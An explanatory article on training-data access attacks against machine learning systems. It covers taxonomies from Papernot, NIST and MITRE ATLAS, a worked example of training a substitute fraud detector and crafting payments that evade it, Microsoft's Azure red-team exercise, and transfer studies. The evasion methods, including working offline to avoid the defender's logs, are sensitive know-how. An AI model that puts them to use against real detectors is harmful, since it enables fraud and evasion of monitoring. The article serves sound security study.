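# Training-data access attacks: what an attacker can do with a model's training data, and how protecting the data limits it

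## What a training-data access attack is

In a training-data access attack, an attacker reads all or part of a machine learning model's training data, or a summary of it, and exploits what they learn without changing the data. They may build a copy of the model and practise attacks on it, or work out records they have not seen. They may also use the data directly, since it can contain personal details, passwords and commercial knowledge. The subject belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data.

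Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives the rules from past cases, instead of people writing them by hand. A bank's fraud detector is a useful example because fraudsters have an obvious reason to attack it. Its life cycle runs from data collection to daily use at the bank.

The bank first collects past card payments, say two million of them, and investigators give each one a label, either fraudulent or honest. A payment together with its label is a record, and the two million records are the training data. The bank stores them in a database and usually in other places too, such as backups, an analyst's laptop and the servers of a contractor who does some of the labelling. Engineers turn each payment into a row of numbers called features (the amount, the hour, the distance from the customer's home, the number of payments in the past hour). During training,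 a learning algorithm uses the records to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's fraud scores match the labels as closely as possible. In deployment, the parameters stay fixed. The model scores each new payment as it arrives, a step called inference, and the bank blocks payments that score too high.

An outsider can have three kinds of access to this system. Read access lets them see the training data, write access lets them change it, and query access lets them send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Anyone with a card has some query access. The model under attack is called the target model. A thief with a stolen card wants an adversarial example, which here is a payment altered slightly so that the target model classifies it as legitimate. If the thief has a copy of the training data, they can train their own model, called a substitute model, and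 use it to look for an adversarial example before trying one at the bank.

### Where the idea comes from

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a 2016 review of security and privacy in machine learning by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, sorts attacks into those on training and those on inference. It begins its list of training attacks with the "simplest and arguably weakest", reading "a summary, partial or all of the training data", and later surveys repeat this wording. An attacker with data of enough quality and volume can train a substitute model and test inputs on it before submitting them to the victim, which the paper describes as offline reconnaissance.

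The passage is a few sentences long and gives no measurement to support either adjective. It also fits slightly awkwardly with the rest of the survey, which lists the same three things (summary, partial or full training data) again among the information an attacker may hold at the inference stage. Papernot and colleagues left privacy during training out of scope as "a traditional access control problem". So the attack was named and ranked from the start, but nobody had taken on the work of studying it.

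In their revised 2018 *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues added that an attacker could read the training data through an open attack or through "an untrusted data collection component", such as a dishonest supplier. They also added a ranking, shown in a diagram, of what an attacker can do to training, from weaker to stronger: read the data, inject new records, modify existing records, or corrupt the learning algorithm itself.

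Later surveys repeated the wording but dropped parts of it. Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, wrote "most straightforward and arguably the weakest" and left out the summary. Oseni, Moustafa and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence*, kept "most straightforward" and left out "weakest" as well. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) went back to "simplest", again with full or partial access only. Each of these descriptions is one line in a list of attacker capabilities. The agreement among the four surveys reflects a single judgement from 2016, not an independent consensus.

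The attack got its formal name from a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). After reviewing more than a dozen papers, including surveys by Papernot's and Chakraborty's groups, Tabassi and colleagues listed "Data Access Attacks" beside poisoning as a training-phase technique. In a data access attack, the attacker obtains some or all of the training data and can use it to create a substitute model. The defence they named was traditional access control, such as encryption. They also pointed out that some defences smooth a model's outputs or hide the gradients an attacker would follow, but an attacker with the training data can train a substitute without that protection.

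NIST took public comments on the draft until December 2019 but never finished it. On 8 March 2023, it withdrew the draft and released a replacement. It published the final version of the replacement as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), and a new edition with the same title (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025.

The 2025 edition dropped the category. For predictive systems such as the fraud detector, it lists six attacker capabilities: control over training data, labels, test inputs, the model and the source code, plus query access. Reading the training data is not on the list and is treated as attacker knowledge instead. An attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, mounts a "white-box" attack, one with almost none mounts a "black-box" attack, and "gray-box" covers the range between. Vassilev and colleagues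 add that access without the power to modify "may still be crucial" for the stronger white-box attacks. In the index of attacks on generative systems, the entry "Training Data Attacks" points to a passage on poisoning.

Vassilev and colleagues split up the rest of the 2019 entry. They leave attacks that resemble ordinary computer intrusion to cybersecurity taxonomies. They still recommend access controls on training data, but now as a protection against poisoning. Their discussion of privacy covers only what leaks from a model after deployment.

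This is reasonable, because copying a database is the same crime whether or not the data was meant for training a model. But a bank that works through the 2025 index line by line will find no entry for a stolen copy of its training table, even though some of what the thief can do with it is specific to machine learning.

### Summary, partial and full access

If reading is a form of knowledge, it needs a notation for what the attacker knows. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) already had a list that began with "the training set (or part of it)" and went on to the features, the learning algorithm and the parameters. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, wrote it as a tuple, an ordered list of four items:

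κ = (D, X, f, w)

Here κ is the attacker's knowledge. D is the training data, a set of n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is the row of features for payment i and yᵢ is its label. X is the feature set, meaning which numbers the bank computes from a payment. f is the learning algorithm together with the quantity it is designed to minimise, and w is the set of parameters learned in training. A hat over a letter means the attacker has only a substitute for that item or an estimate of it.

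An attacker who knows everything has (D, X, f, w): the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the parameters. The black-box attacker that Demontis and colleagues study has (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). This attacker knows the features, gathers similar data and uses it to estimate the algorithm and parameters. An attacker with training-data access falls between these two. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, wrote this case as (D, X, f̂, ŵ), using M instead of f. The attacker knows the data but estimates the algorithm and parameters. Their example is a model that learned from public data.

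The position of D in the tuple matters more than the even row of four letters suggests. Training picks the w that makes the average error over the records small, in symbols

L(D, w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, xᵢ, w),

where ℓ is the error on one record, usually with an added term that discourages extreme parameters. An attacker who has D and X and also learns f can therefore run the bank's training again and arrive somewhere near w. They will rarely land exactly on it, since many algorithms start from random numbers. Going the other way is much harder: w is a condensed product of the records and does not list them.

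In the formulas, the attacker knows the feature set X, though whether a real attacker does depends on which copy of the data they read. The table that the engineers feed to the algorithm shows the features in its column headings, but an attacker who steals only the raw payment log has to guess which features the engineers computed from it.

With D fixed, the three degrees of access can be exact. Full access means holding all n records with their labels.

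Partial access means holding only some of D, and it is usually measured by the share of records. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a test of defences against adversarial examples, compared attackers who held 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 1% of the original training set and could also query the defended model. Even 1% of the bank's records is 20,000 payments. Access can also be partial by column, which the share of records does not capture. An attacker who holds every payment but no labels has a great deal of personal data but no direct record of what the bank considers fraud.

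Papernot and colleagues do not define "summary". The word most naturally means a result computed from D that contains no individual record, such as the share of payments marked as fraud, the average amount per merchant type, or a chart of fraud by hour. The attacker then holds g(D) for some function g, but not D or any part of it.

The line between a summary and a part of the data is less clear than the definition suggests, because a summary can reveal individual records. Suppose the bank publishes the number and average size of frauds in each town. If a town has only one fraud, the average is the size of that fraud. If a town has nine frauds averaging £100 on Monday and ten averaging £130 on Tuesday, the new fraud was for 10 × 130 − 9 × 100 = £400. Dinur and Nissim developed a general method for recovering individual data from published statistics in this way. Vassilev and colleagues report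 that later work made the method feasible by cutting the number of statistics it requires from exponential to polynomial.

The attacker at the bottom of the scale never touches D. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2018) distinguishes an attacker who knows some or all of the data from one who draws a surrogate set from the same distribution, and treats the surrogate case as more realistic. A thief who buys records of a million card payments from another bank has such a surrogate. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that even "zero-knowledge" attackers effectively know something about the training data, if not the exact samples. For example, anybody can guess that a fraud detector learned from card payments. Neither the purchase nor the guess is read access, because none of the information came from D.

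### How it differs from neighbouring attacks

Poisoning means changing training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. It requires some form of write access, but not necessarily read access. In Chakraborty and colleagues' scheme, an attacker who injects records has no access to the existing training data, and only an attacker who modifies existing records has full access to it. For example, a fraudster who opens fifty bank accounts and makes misleading payments from them is injecting records without seeing any other customer's.

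Copying a model through queries, which Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction, is closer because it can also produce a substitute model, but the labels come from a different source. An attacker with query access sends payments to the bank and records the model's answers, including its mistakes, while an attacker with read access has the investigators' own labels and never needs to contact the model. The bank can limit the number of queries or watch for suspicious ones, but neither measure affects an attacker who works from a stolen file.

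Other attacks work in the opposite direction, from the model back to the data. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to work out whether a given record was in its training data. Reconstruction recovers the content of records. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) mentions social security numbers that researchers recovered from a trained language model. Securing the database does not prevent these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a model may leak its training data even if cryptography kept that data confidential throughout training. In a training-data access attack, the attacker reads the data first, and the model may not exist yet. But one kind of attack can lead to the other, because someone who extracts records from a model can then do whatever partial access to the training data allows.

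### Hard cases

Suppose the bank had trained its detector on a public dataset of card payments. Everyone has full read access, and Muñoz-González and colleagues' tuple fits exactly. But downloading a public file becomes an attack only when somebody uses the file to get past the bank's detector, so the definition has to include the exploitation as well as the reading. Access control is useless here because everyone can already read the dataset. The bank can still protect the fact that it used this dataset, and any private records it added. If it added some, the public file gives only partial access.

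A leaked labelling guide falls outside the definition, even though a thief might prefer it to a thousand payments. The bank's guide might tell investigators to mark a payment as fraud if the card was reported stolen within two days, or if six purchases fall within an hour in different towns. It contains no records, and it isn't a summary of D because it existed before D and was used to make it. The leak still improves D̂ in the tuple, since the attacker can collect other payments and label them just as the bank would. The leak does fall within the definition if the guide illustrates its rules with real payments, which gives the reader partial access to D, or if it includes a summary, such as a fraud rate of about two payments in a thousand that someone counted from the records.

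A training-data access attack doesn't require a break-in. An analyst who opens the training table every morning for work carries one out by selling a copy or using it to help a friend get a stolen card approved, because the analyst has read the data, left it unchanged and exploited it. Papernot and colleagues' 2018 version divides the actors around a system into data owners, providers, consumers and outsiders. Any of them may be trusted, untrusted or partially trusted, which means trusted for some actions and not for others. The analyst is partially trusted. Encryption and passwords don't stop the analyst or the labelling contractor, since both have permission to read the data.

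### "Simplest" and "weakest"

The 2016 phrase makes two claims that need different evidence, because "simplest" describes what the attacker has to do and "weakest" describes what they gain from it.

Reading the training data is technically simpler than poisoning it, because copying a file takes no knowledge of machine learning. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe poisoning as two nested problems. The attacker searches for the records that will do the most damage, and to judge each candidate must work out what model would result from training on it. Cruder poisoning methods require control over much of the data. In one experiment that Papernot and colleagues cite, an attacker who flipped labels at random had to flip about 40% of them to degrade the classifier.

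*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed practitioners and found that 71.6% described their training data as not accessible and 6.6% as publicly accessible. These answers reflect how access is meant to work, and the survey did not test whether an attacker could get in. Still, they suggest that most attackers would have to steal read access, whereas some query access comes with being a customer. The attack is simple once the attacker can read the data, which is a narrower claim than the surveys' wording suggests.

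"Weakest" is harder to define, partly because it has a technical meaning. Papernot and colleagues call an adversary weaker if they have less access to the system and its data. The weakest attack is then the one that assumes least about the attacker, which should not reassure a defender, because more people can carry it out. This definition also makes "weakest" mean nearly the same as "simplest", and it can't fully rank the attacks. Modifying records includes reading them, so an attacker who can modify records is stronger than one who can only read them. But an attacker can inject records without being able to read any. The fraudster with fifty accounts is in that position, while the analyst with a read-only login can only read, so neither has all of the other's access.

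Calling read access the "weakest" attack is informative only if it refers to what the attacker gains, which depends on the attacker's aim. If the aim is to control the model, reading the data is the weakest option on the list, because it doesn't change the trained model. The attacker can only practice on a substitute model, which is useful to the extent that inputs that fool the substitute also fool the target. Papernot and colleagues probably had this aim in mind, since they describe the attack as reconnaissance and leave the confidentiality of data during training out of their survey. If the aim is to get the data, the order reverses. Membership inference gives a probable answer about whether the training data included a particular customer, one customer at a time, while someone with full read access already has all two million payments. A blackmailer could use that file without needing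 the fraud detector.

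## How an attacker builds a substitute model from training data

An attacker trains a substitute model on the records they have read, searches for inputs that the substitute gets wrong, and sends those inputs to the target model. The attacker does everything before the last step on their own computer.

### Training the substitute

The thief from the bank example starts with m labelled payments. If they copied the bank's whole table, m is two million. They choose a learning algorithm, which doesn't have to be the bank's, and look for the parameters that make its average error on those payments small:

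ŵ = argmin over v of [ (1/m) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, xᵢ, v) + λ Ω(v) ]

"Argmin" means the value of v that makes the bracket as small as possible. As before, ℓ is the error on one payment and the added term, here Ω(v), discourages extreme parameters, while λ sets how much that term counts. Adding this term, which is called regularisation, stops a model from fitting individual records too closely and matters a good deal for the attack.

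A thief with the full table and the right algorithm can come close to repeating the bank's training. A thief with a tenth of the table, or with the wrong algorithm, will get a model that gives the same result as the bank's on most payments but not all.

### Searching for an input that the substitute gets wrong

The thief now has a payment x that they want to make, whose true label y is fraud. They look for an altered version x′. Demontis and colleagues write the search as

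maximise ℓ(y, x′, ŵ) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub

The thief wants the substitute's error on the altered payment to be as large as possible. The distance between the original and altered payments is ‖x′ − x‖, and ε is the largest distance the thief will accept. The last condition gives every feature a lower and an upper limit. If the thief can't change the hour of the payment, they set both limits to its current value. An attacker who had stolen the model would solve the same problem with the real parameters w instead of ŵ.

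Demontis and colleagues use −y·f(x′) as the error, where f(x′) is the model's score and the label y is +1 for fraud and −1 for legitimate. For a fraudulent payment, maximising the error means making the fraud score as low as possible.

The search uses the gradient, written ∇, a list of numbers that show how fast the error rate rises as each feature increases. The attacker starts at x, takes a step in the direction of the gradient, moves the result back within the limits if it falls outside them, and repeats until the error stops rising. In the experiments by Demontis and colleagues, this usually took about a hundred rounds. The search can get stuck at a point where the error is higher than at nearby points but not the highest possible, so for the more complicated models they also ran it from a second starting point, taken from the opposite class.

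There is a cruder version with a single step. The fast gradient sign method, which Papernot and colleagues describe, changes every feature by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the error:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ)

A handwritten-digit model with close to the best accuracy of its day misclassified 89.4% of the inputs that researchers made this way. The researchers had access to the model itself, so the figure shows how easy the search is but does not measure transfer.

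Some models, such as decision trees, have no gradient to follow, but the thief can search on a substitute of another type.

### A worked example with six payments

A very small case shows where a substitute helps and where it misleads. For this example only, let x be the amount of a payment in hundreds of pounds and y its distance from the customer's home in hundreds of kilometres. The bank has six records:

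| Label | Records (x, y) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | (4,4), (6,4), (5,7) | (5,5) |
| Legitimate | (1,0), (1,1), (1,2) | (1,1) |

The bank's model assigns a new payment to the class with the nearer average. The points equally far from both averages form the line x + y = 6, and the model flags anything above it as fraud.

The thief has copied four of the six records: (4,4), (6,4), (1,0) and (1,2). The two fraud records average (5,4) and the two legitimate ones average (1,1), so the substitute's boundary is 4x + 3y = 19.5.

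Suppose the thief wants to spend £400 at a shop 300 km from the customer's home, which is the point (4,3). The bank's model flags the payment because 4 + 3 = 7 is above 6, and the substitute flags it because 16 + 9 = 25 is above 19.5. The thief cuts the amount to £200 and tests (2,3) on the substitute, which classifies the payment as legitimate because 4 + 9 = 13 is below 19.5. The bank's model does the same because 2 + 3 = 5 is below 6, so the substitute correctly predicted its decision.

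Next the thief tries £100 at 600 km, the point (1,6), and both models flag this too. The thief then finds a shop at 510 km and tests (1,5.1). The substitute's score is 4 + 15.3 = 19.3, just under its boundary. But the bank's model gives 1 + 5.1 = 6.1, which is still above 6, so the bank blocks the payment.

The two boundaries cross at (1.5, 4.5). Above £150, every payment that gets past the substitute also gets past the bank. Below £150, the substitute accepts a thin wedge of payments that the bank blocks. At £100, the wedge runs from 500 km to about 517 km, and the thief's payment fell inside it. A shop at 490 km would have worked against both models, so the thief's mistake was to stop as soon as the substitute's output changed. Demontis and colleagues avoid this by searching for the largest error within ε. Earlier work often looked for the smallest change that flips the output, which leaves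 inputs close to the substitute's boundary, where a small difference between the models is enough to make them fail against the target.

The thief lacked two of the six records, but only one of them made a difference. The record (1,1) is exactly the average of the other two legitimate payments, so adding it would not change the model, and a thief missing only that record would have a perfect copy. The entire gap between the two boundaries comes from (5,7), the most distant fraud, which raises the fraud average from (5,4) to (5,5). A thief missing only (5,7) would have the same flawed model as the thief with four records.

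The quality of the substitute depends less on the share of records an attacker holds than on whether the missing records differ from them. If records are missing at random from a table of two million payments, the substitute suffers little, because the remaining records look much the same. A systematic gap does more harm. For example, if the attacker's records came from an office that handles only local payments, the substitute will probably be least reliable for distant ones.

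### Why the same input fools both models

Demontis and colleagues measure transfer as the target's error on an input that the attacker made with the substitute. Let δ̂ be the change the attacker found. For small changes, a straight-line approximation gives

ℓ(y, x + δ̂, w) ≈ ℓ(y, x, w) + δ̂ · ∇ℓ

where ∇ℓ is the target's gradient at x. If the attacker measures distance in the ordinary way, the best change of length ε is a step straight along the substitute's gradient. Putting that step into the approximation gives the rise in the target's error:

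Δℓ = ε × ‖∇ℓ‖ × cos θ

Here ‖∇ℓ‖ is the size of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attacker who holds the target has θ = 0 and cos θ = 1, which gives the attack its maximum effect. The cosine is therefore the fraction of that maximum that remains when the attacker uses a substitute. Demontis and colleagues call it gradient alignment. In their tests, it correlated with how similar the attacker's changes were with the substitute and with the real model, and with how much of the damage carried over to the target.

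In the six-payment example, the bank's fraud score falls fastest in the direction (−4,−4). The score of the substitute, which was built from four stolen records, falls fastest in the direction (−4,−3). The angle between these directions is about 8 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.99. Suppose the thief's payment is at (1,6) and they can change both amount and distance. If they follow the substitute's direction, they cross the bank's boundary after a step of 0.714, about 1% longer than the shortest possible step of 0.707. But they cross the substitute's boundary after only 0.5, and if they stop there, the bank's model still classifies the payment as fraud.

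The formula also includes the size of the target's gradient, which the attacker can't influence. A target with large gradients reacts strongly to small changes, however the attacker found them. Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines, and made a complex and a simple version with each learning algorithm, mainly by weakening or strengthening regularisation. For every algorithm they could attack directly, the simple version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. This comparison works only between models trained with the same algorithm, because a larger gradient in one type of model than in another doesn't show which is easier to fool.

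Complexity affects the substitute differently. A complex model fitted to one sample of records has an error surface full of small bumps, whose positions depend on the sample. The attacker's search tends to end on one of these bumps, so the input it finds works against the substitute because of a quirk in the attacker's sample that the target doesn't share. A simple substitute has a smoother surface, so the search is more likely to follow a slope that both models have.

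Experiments by Demontis and colleagues support this. They used 5,900 images to train each target and a separate 5,900 to train each substitute, sent no queries to the target, and repeated this ten times. Adversarial examples made with simple substitutes transferred better on average, even when the substitutes were trained on only a fifth of their data, but they needed larger changes. A thief who doesn't know what model the bank uses should therefore practise on a simpler one than they imagine the bank has, even though it will be a less faithful copy.

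They found much the same with Android malware, where the attack could only add features to an app (up to 30) so that the malicious code would keep working. The exception was random forests, which combine many decision trees. These were easy to fool on the digits but much more robust on the malware. In the digit model, one tree separated eights from nines by checking whether a pixel was above 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had moved that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On the malware, the attack altered only a few features, so it was unlikely to hit one that mattered in every tree. How well an attack transfers therefore depends on what the attacker can change as well as on the two models.

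Adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels so that it learns to resist them, can also make the model a better substitute for an attacker to use. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested this on image classifiers in *Defense That Attacks*. They built 36 types of model, used a selection of them as substitutes and targets, and made the attacks without querying the targets. Adversarially trained targets were 48.09% accurate on inputs made with ordinary substitutes, but only 13.16% accurate on inputs made with adversarially trained substitutes. The gap was much smaller for ordinary targets, which were 32.88% and 26.58% accurate respectively.

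According to Awad and colleagues, the likely reason is that adversarial training leads different models to rely on similar features, so they share weaknesses. The attack allowed fairly large changes, up to 16 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, and these percentages can't be assumed to apply to card payments. But an attacker who has read the training data has the labelled records that adversarial training requires, so if the bank hardens its detector this way, the thief can harden the substitute in the same way.

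### Microsoft's exercise on an Azure service

Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks its own organisation to find weaknesses, tried the whole attack chain on an internal service in Azure, the company's cloud computing business. Hyrum Anderson, then principal architect of the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group, described the exercise in a security conference talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021). The fullest published account of the talk is Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021).

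The service was a web portal where people requested virtual machines or containers, which are software environments that share a physical server with others. A machine learning model decided which server would host each one. The team wanted to make the model put too many of them on one server.

The exercise assumed that they started with valid credentials for the service, because real attackers can usually get credentials through phishing or from an employee who reuses a password. Once inside, they found that anybody had read-only access to the training data and could view key parts of the process that collected it. In the notation of the previous section, they had D and a good idea of X, but neither f nor w.

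From this they built their own version of the model. Anderson called it a "poor man's" replica and said it was probably not identical to the real one. It was still good enough for the team to work out offline which resource requests would lead to an "oversubscribed" server, one allocated beyond its capacity.

Then they logged in through a different account and made those requests. They filled the resulting virtual machines with programs that used as much processor time and memory as possible. The other containers on the same server could no longer get the resources they needed, which is a denial of service.

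MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains widely used catalogues of attack techniques, has a record of what is almost certainly the same exercise. Microsoft supplied the record, and an early version on the *Case Studies Page* of MITRE's first machine learning catalogue names the Azure Red Team and the Azure Trustworthy ML team. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the team gathered information about the model and used a valid account to enter the network. There they found "the model file of the target ML model and the necessary training data" and copied both out. They used the model and data to make adversarial examples offline, submitted these to an exposed interface to check that they worked on the production system, and then replayed them to carry out the attack.

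Both versions include the same valid account, training data, offline work and result, but they differ on which model the team had. In Anderson's talk, the team built an imperfect replica from data, while in MITRE's record it had the real model file, and an attacker with the real model doesn't need a substitute. Both versions come from Microsoft, so neither is obviously closer to the source. Anderson's is more detailed and explains why the team worked as it did, while MITRE's is a list of one-line steps fitted to catalogue entries. The team may have found a model file and still done most of its planning on a replica, but neither version includes this.

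If Anderson's version is right, the exercise is direct evidence that reading the training data and knowing something about how it was collected can be enough to attack a production system, whereas on MITRE's version it mainly shows what happens when someone steals a model. Neither Dark Reading's report nor MITRE's list of steps gives a figure for how often the replica's predictions were correct, so even on Anderson's version the evidence is one success by a team that began with a working login.

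Most of what the team did was ordinary intrusion, such as finding a valid account and taking data. The AI Vulnerability Database entry (AVID, 2023) describes these techniques interleaved with steps specific to machine learning. Anderson recommended, among other things, a sanity check on the model's decisions, such as a rule against overloading a server. That rule would have stopped this attack however good the replica was, because it doesn't depend on secrecy.

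### Why it helps to work offline

Every attempt a thief made on the bank's live detector would leave a record, and a few strange declined payments could get the card blocked before the thief learned anything useful. With a substitute, the thief can test a million variations, and nothing appears in the bank's logs until the real payment.

Anderson gave this as the reason for building the replica. According to Dark Reading, the team didn't know what logging, monitoring or auditing the deployed model had, and wouldn't have known even with direct access to it. Switching accounts for the final step also helped, because anyone who investigated the overload would have started from an account that had done none of the earlier work.

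A defender may still get a warning from outside the model. Copying the training table can leave a trace in the storage system's logs, although in the Azure exercise anyone could view the data, so reading it would have looked normal. In MITRE's version, the defender had another chance to notice, because the team tested its examples on the production interface before the main attack. MITRE notes that such tests are hard to detect, since an attacker may need only a few queries, or none if they have an offline copy of the model.

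An attacker who has no contact with the target also can't check the substitute against it. The thief at 510 km won't discover that the substitute is wrong about that payment until the bank blocks it, and by then the attempt is in the logs. The thief can lower this risk by moving further past the substitute's boundary than seems necessary, but that requires a larger change, and the payment may then no longer be worth making.

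### Where the attack sits in MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS (the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) lists techniques for attacking AI and groups them by the attacker's goal at each stage. It grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE launched in October 2020 with contributions from 11 organisations (Microsoft, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think*, 2020). MITRE now updates it monthly, according to MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026).

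The July 2026 release has no single entry for reading training data and exploiting it. The attack is spread over several:

| What the attacker does | ATLAS entry | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads a public dataset that the victim used, or a similar one | Datasets (AML.T0002.000) | Demonstrated |
| Gathers private data or models inside the victim's systems | AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035) | Realized |
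| Trains a substitute on what they gathered | Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts (AML.T0005.000) | Demonstrated |
| Makes adversarial examples on the substitute for use on the target | Black-Box Transfer (AML.T0043.002) | Demonstrated |
| Checks that the attack works before using it | Verify Attack (AML.T0042) | Demonstrated |

MITRE calls a substitute model a "proxy". The last three entries belong to the AI Attack Staging stage, and MITRE warns that attackers can do some of this work offline, which makes it difficult to prevent.

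The maturity column shows the level of evidence for each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

MITRE files the Azure exercise under White-Box Optimization, the entry for attackers who have full access to the target model, because its version of the exercise includes the model file. Anderson's version would belong under the proxy and transfer entries. The closest match under those entries is an attack on a commercial face identification service. The team trained a proxy on representative open-source data, used it to design a visual pattern, and fooled the service with a printed copy. They had no access to the service's own training data, but they queried the service to learn which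 identities it recognised. In other ATLAS cases, including attacks on Proofpoint's email filter and Kaspersky's malware detector, researchers built the proxy from the target's own outputs.

By these grades, real attackers do collect private AI material, but MITRE has no confirmed incident in which one of them trained a substitute on it. This may be partly because they have easier options. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers of machine learning systems mostly use simple tactics, and Anderson had seen the same gap between research and practice at Microsoft. Training a substitute is also the step that a victim is least likely to notice. A bank might discover that a table was stolen and, months later, that its detector had missed a run of frauds, but it would have no record of what the thief did in between.

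## How much the exact training data adds to the attack

The argument for calling this the weakest attack has two premises. The first is that a substitute model works nearly as well when trained on other data of the same kind as on the target's own records. The second is that attackers can easily get such data, or can send inputs to the target model and use its answers as labels. If both are true, a thief gains little by copying the bank's two million payment records instead of collecting payment records elsewhere.

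The studies that test the first premise most directly date from before 2025, and most use image classifiers that are small by current standards. Their results don't all agree.

### Training on other records of the same kind

The oldest comparison comes from Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They split the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two neural networks of different designs on the first half, and a third network with one of those designs on the second half. For each network, they changed a set of test images just enough to make it misread every one, then tried the altered images on the other two networks. They then repeated the test with larger changes in the same direction.

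The table gives the share of altered images that the target misclassified. Each cell has two figures because either network in a pair can serve as the substitute.

| What the substitute and target share | Smallest change | Larger change |
|---|---|---|
| Training records, but not design | 6% and 26% | 96% and 98% |
| Design, but not training records | 6% and 8% | 27% and 43% |
| Neither | 5% and 8% | 22% and 50% |

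The smallest changes hardly raised the error rate of a network trained on different records above the roughly 2% for unaltered images. These changes move an image just past the substitute's boundary, which may not be past the other network's. The larger changes transferred in every case, but far better between networks trained on the same records. This is evidence against the first premise, but it comes from only three small networks and one split of the data.

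A year later, the exact data made much less difference in an attack on a working system. Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked PDFrate, an online service that scores how likely a PDF file is to be malicious, from 0 to 100%. Its developers had trained it on 10,000 files from a public collection and had described 135 of its 202 features. The attackers could alter 68 features by inserting text where PDFrate reads it but PDF readers skip it.

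Šrndić and Laskov started with 100 malicious files, nearly all of which scored 100%, and attacked with four levels of knowledge. They always knew the published features. In two of the four cases they also had the real training files, and in the other two they used a stand-in collection of the same size, built from a virus-scanning site and web searches. When they had to guess the learning algorithm, using the real files instead of the stand-ins lowered the median score from about 34% to 29%. When they knew the algorithm and used a different method of attack, the real files lowered it from 37% to 28%. Attacks using the stand-in files had already achieved most of the drop from 100%, and the researchers called knowledge of the training data "helpful but not crucial".

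The exact training data improved the attackers' predictions of the real service's scores far more than it improved the attack itself. When the attackers trained their local copy of the detector on stand-in files, it predicted a median score of 18%, but the real service gave the same files 37%. When they trained it on the real training files, it predicted 29% and the service gave 28%.

One type of classifier, trained on the stand-in files, was 99.5% accurate on those files but only 61% accurate on PDFrate's own. When trained on PDFrate's files, the same type of classifier was 98.5% accurate on the stand-ins. So the stand-in collection lacked something that the real one contained, and the attackers could discover this only because they had both.

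Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied how much training data the attacker and target shared. Each got half of an image collection, with the halves overlapping by 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The number of training images stayed the same, so a larger training set could not explain a better attack. Both sides used the same network design, and the attacker sent no queries. The researchers also varied how many classes the two models had in common. They ran each combination five times and measured success as the fall in the target's accuracy.

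They expected success to rise with overlap, but whether it did depended on the collection. A correlation of +1 would mean that success rose in step with the share of common records, and −1 that it fell in step. They found:

| Image collection | Correlation between shared records and success |
|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet (photographs, 100 classes) | +0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | +0.81 |
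| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 10 classes) | +0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | −0.43 |

On CIFAR-10, attackers with none of the target's images did better than attackers with all of them, and Richards and colleagues had no explanation. The correlations measure how consistently success rose, but not by how much. They also include cases where the two models recognised different classes, which itself affects the attack.

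To remove that effect, the researchers changed the attack so that at each step it hid a random selection of the substitute's classes and averaged the result over many such selections. This kept the altered image from depending on any class that the target might lack. With this version, success rose fairly smoothly with the proportion of shared records on both 100-class collections. Shared records therefore probably help, but a mismatch in classes can hide the benefit.

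Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, studied the three things DUMB stands for, any of which an attacker may get wrong: dataset sources, model architecture (the design of the network) and balance (the share of training records in each class). They collected photographs from Bing and Google for three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They trained 72 models, one for each combination of task, search engine, three network designs and four class balances, and ran nearly 13,000 tests.

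Attacks worked best when both models had the same design, even if the photographs came from different search engines, and barely worked when the designs differed. In the MNIST study, by contrast, transfer was highest between networks with different designs trained on the same records. The two studies differ in almost every other respect, including network size and attack method, so they don't show whether design or training data matters more in general.

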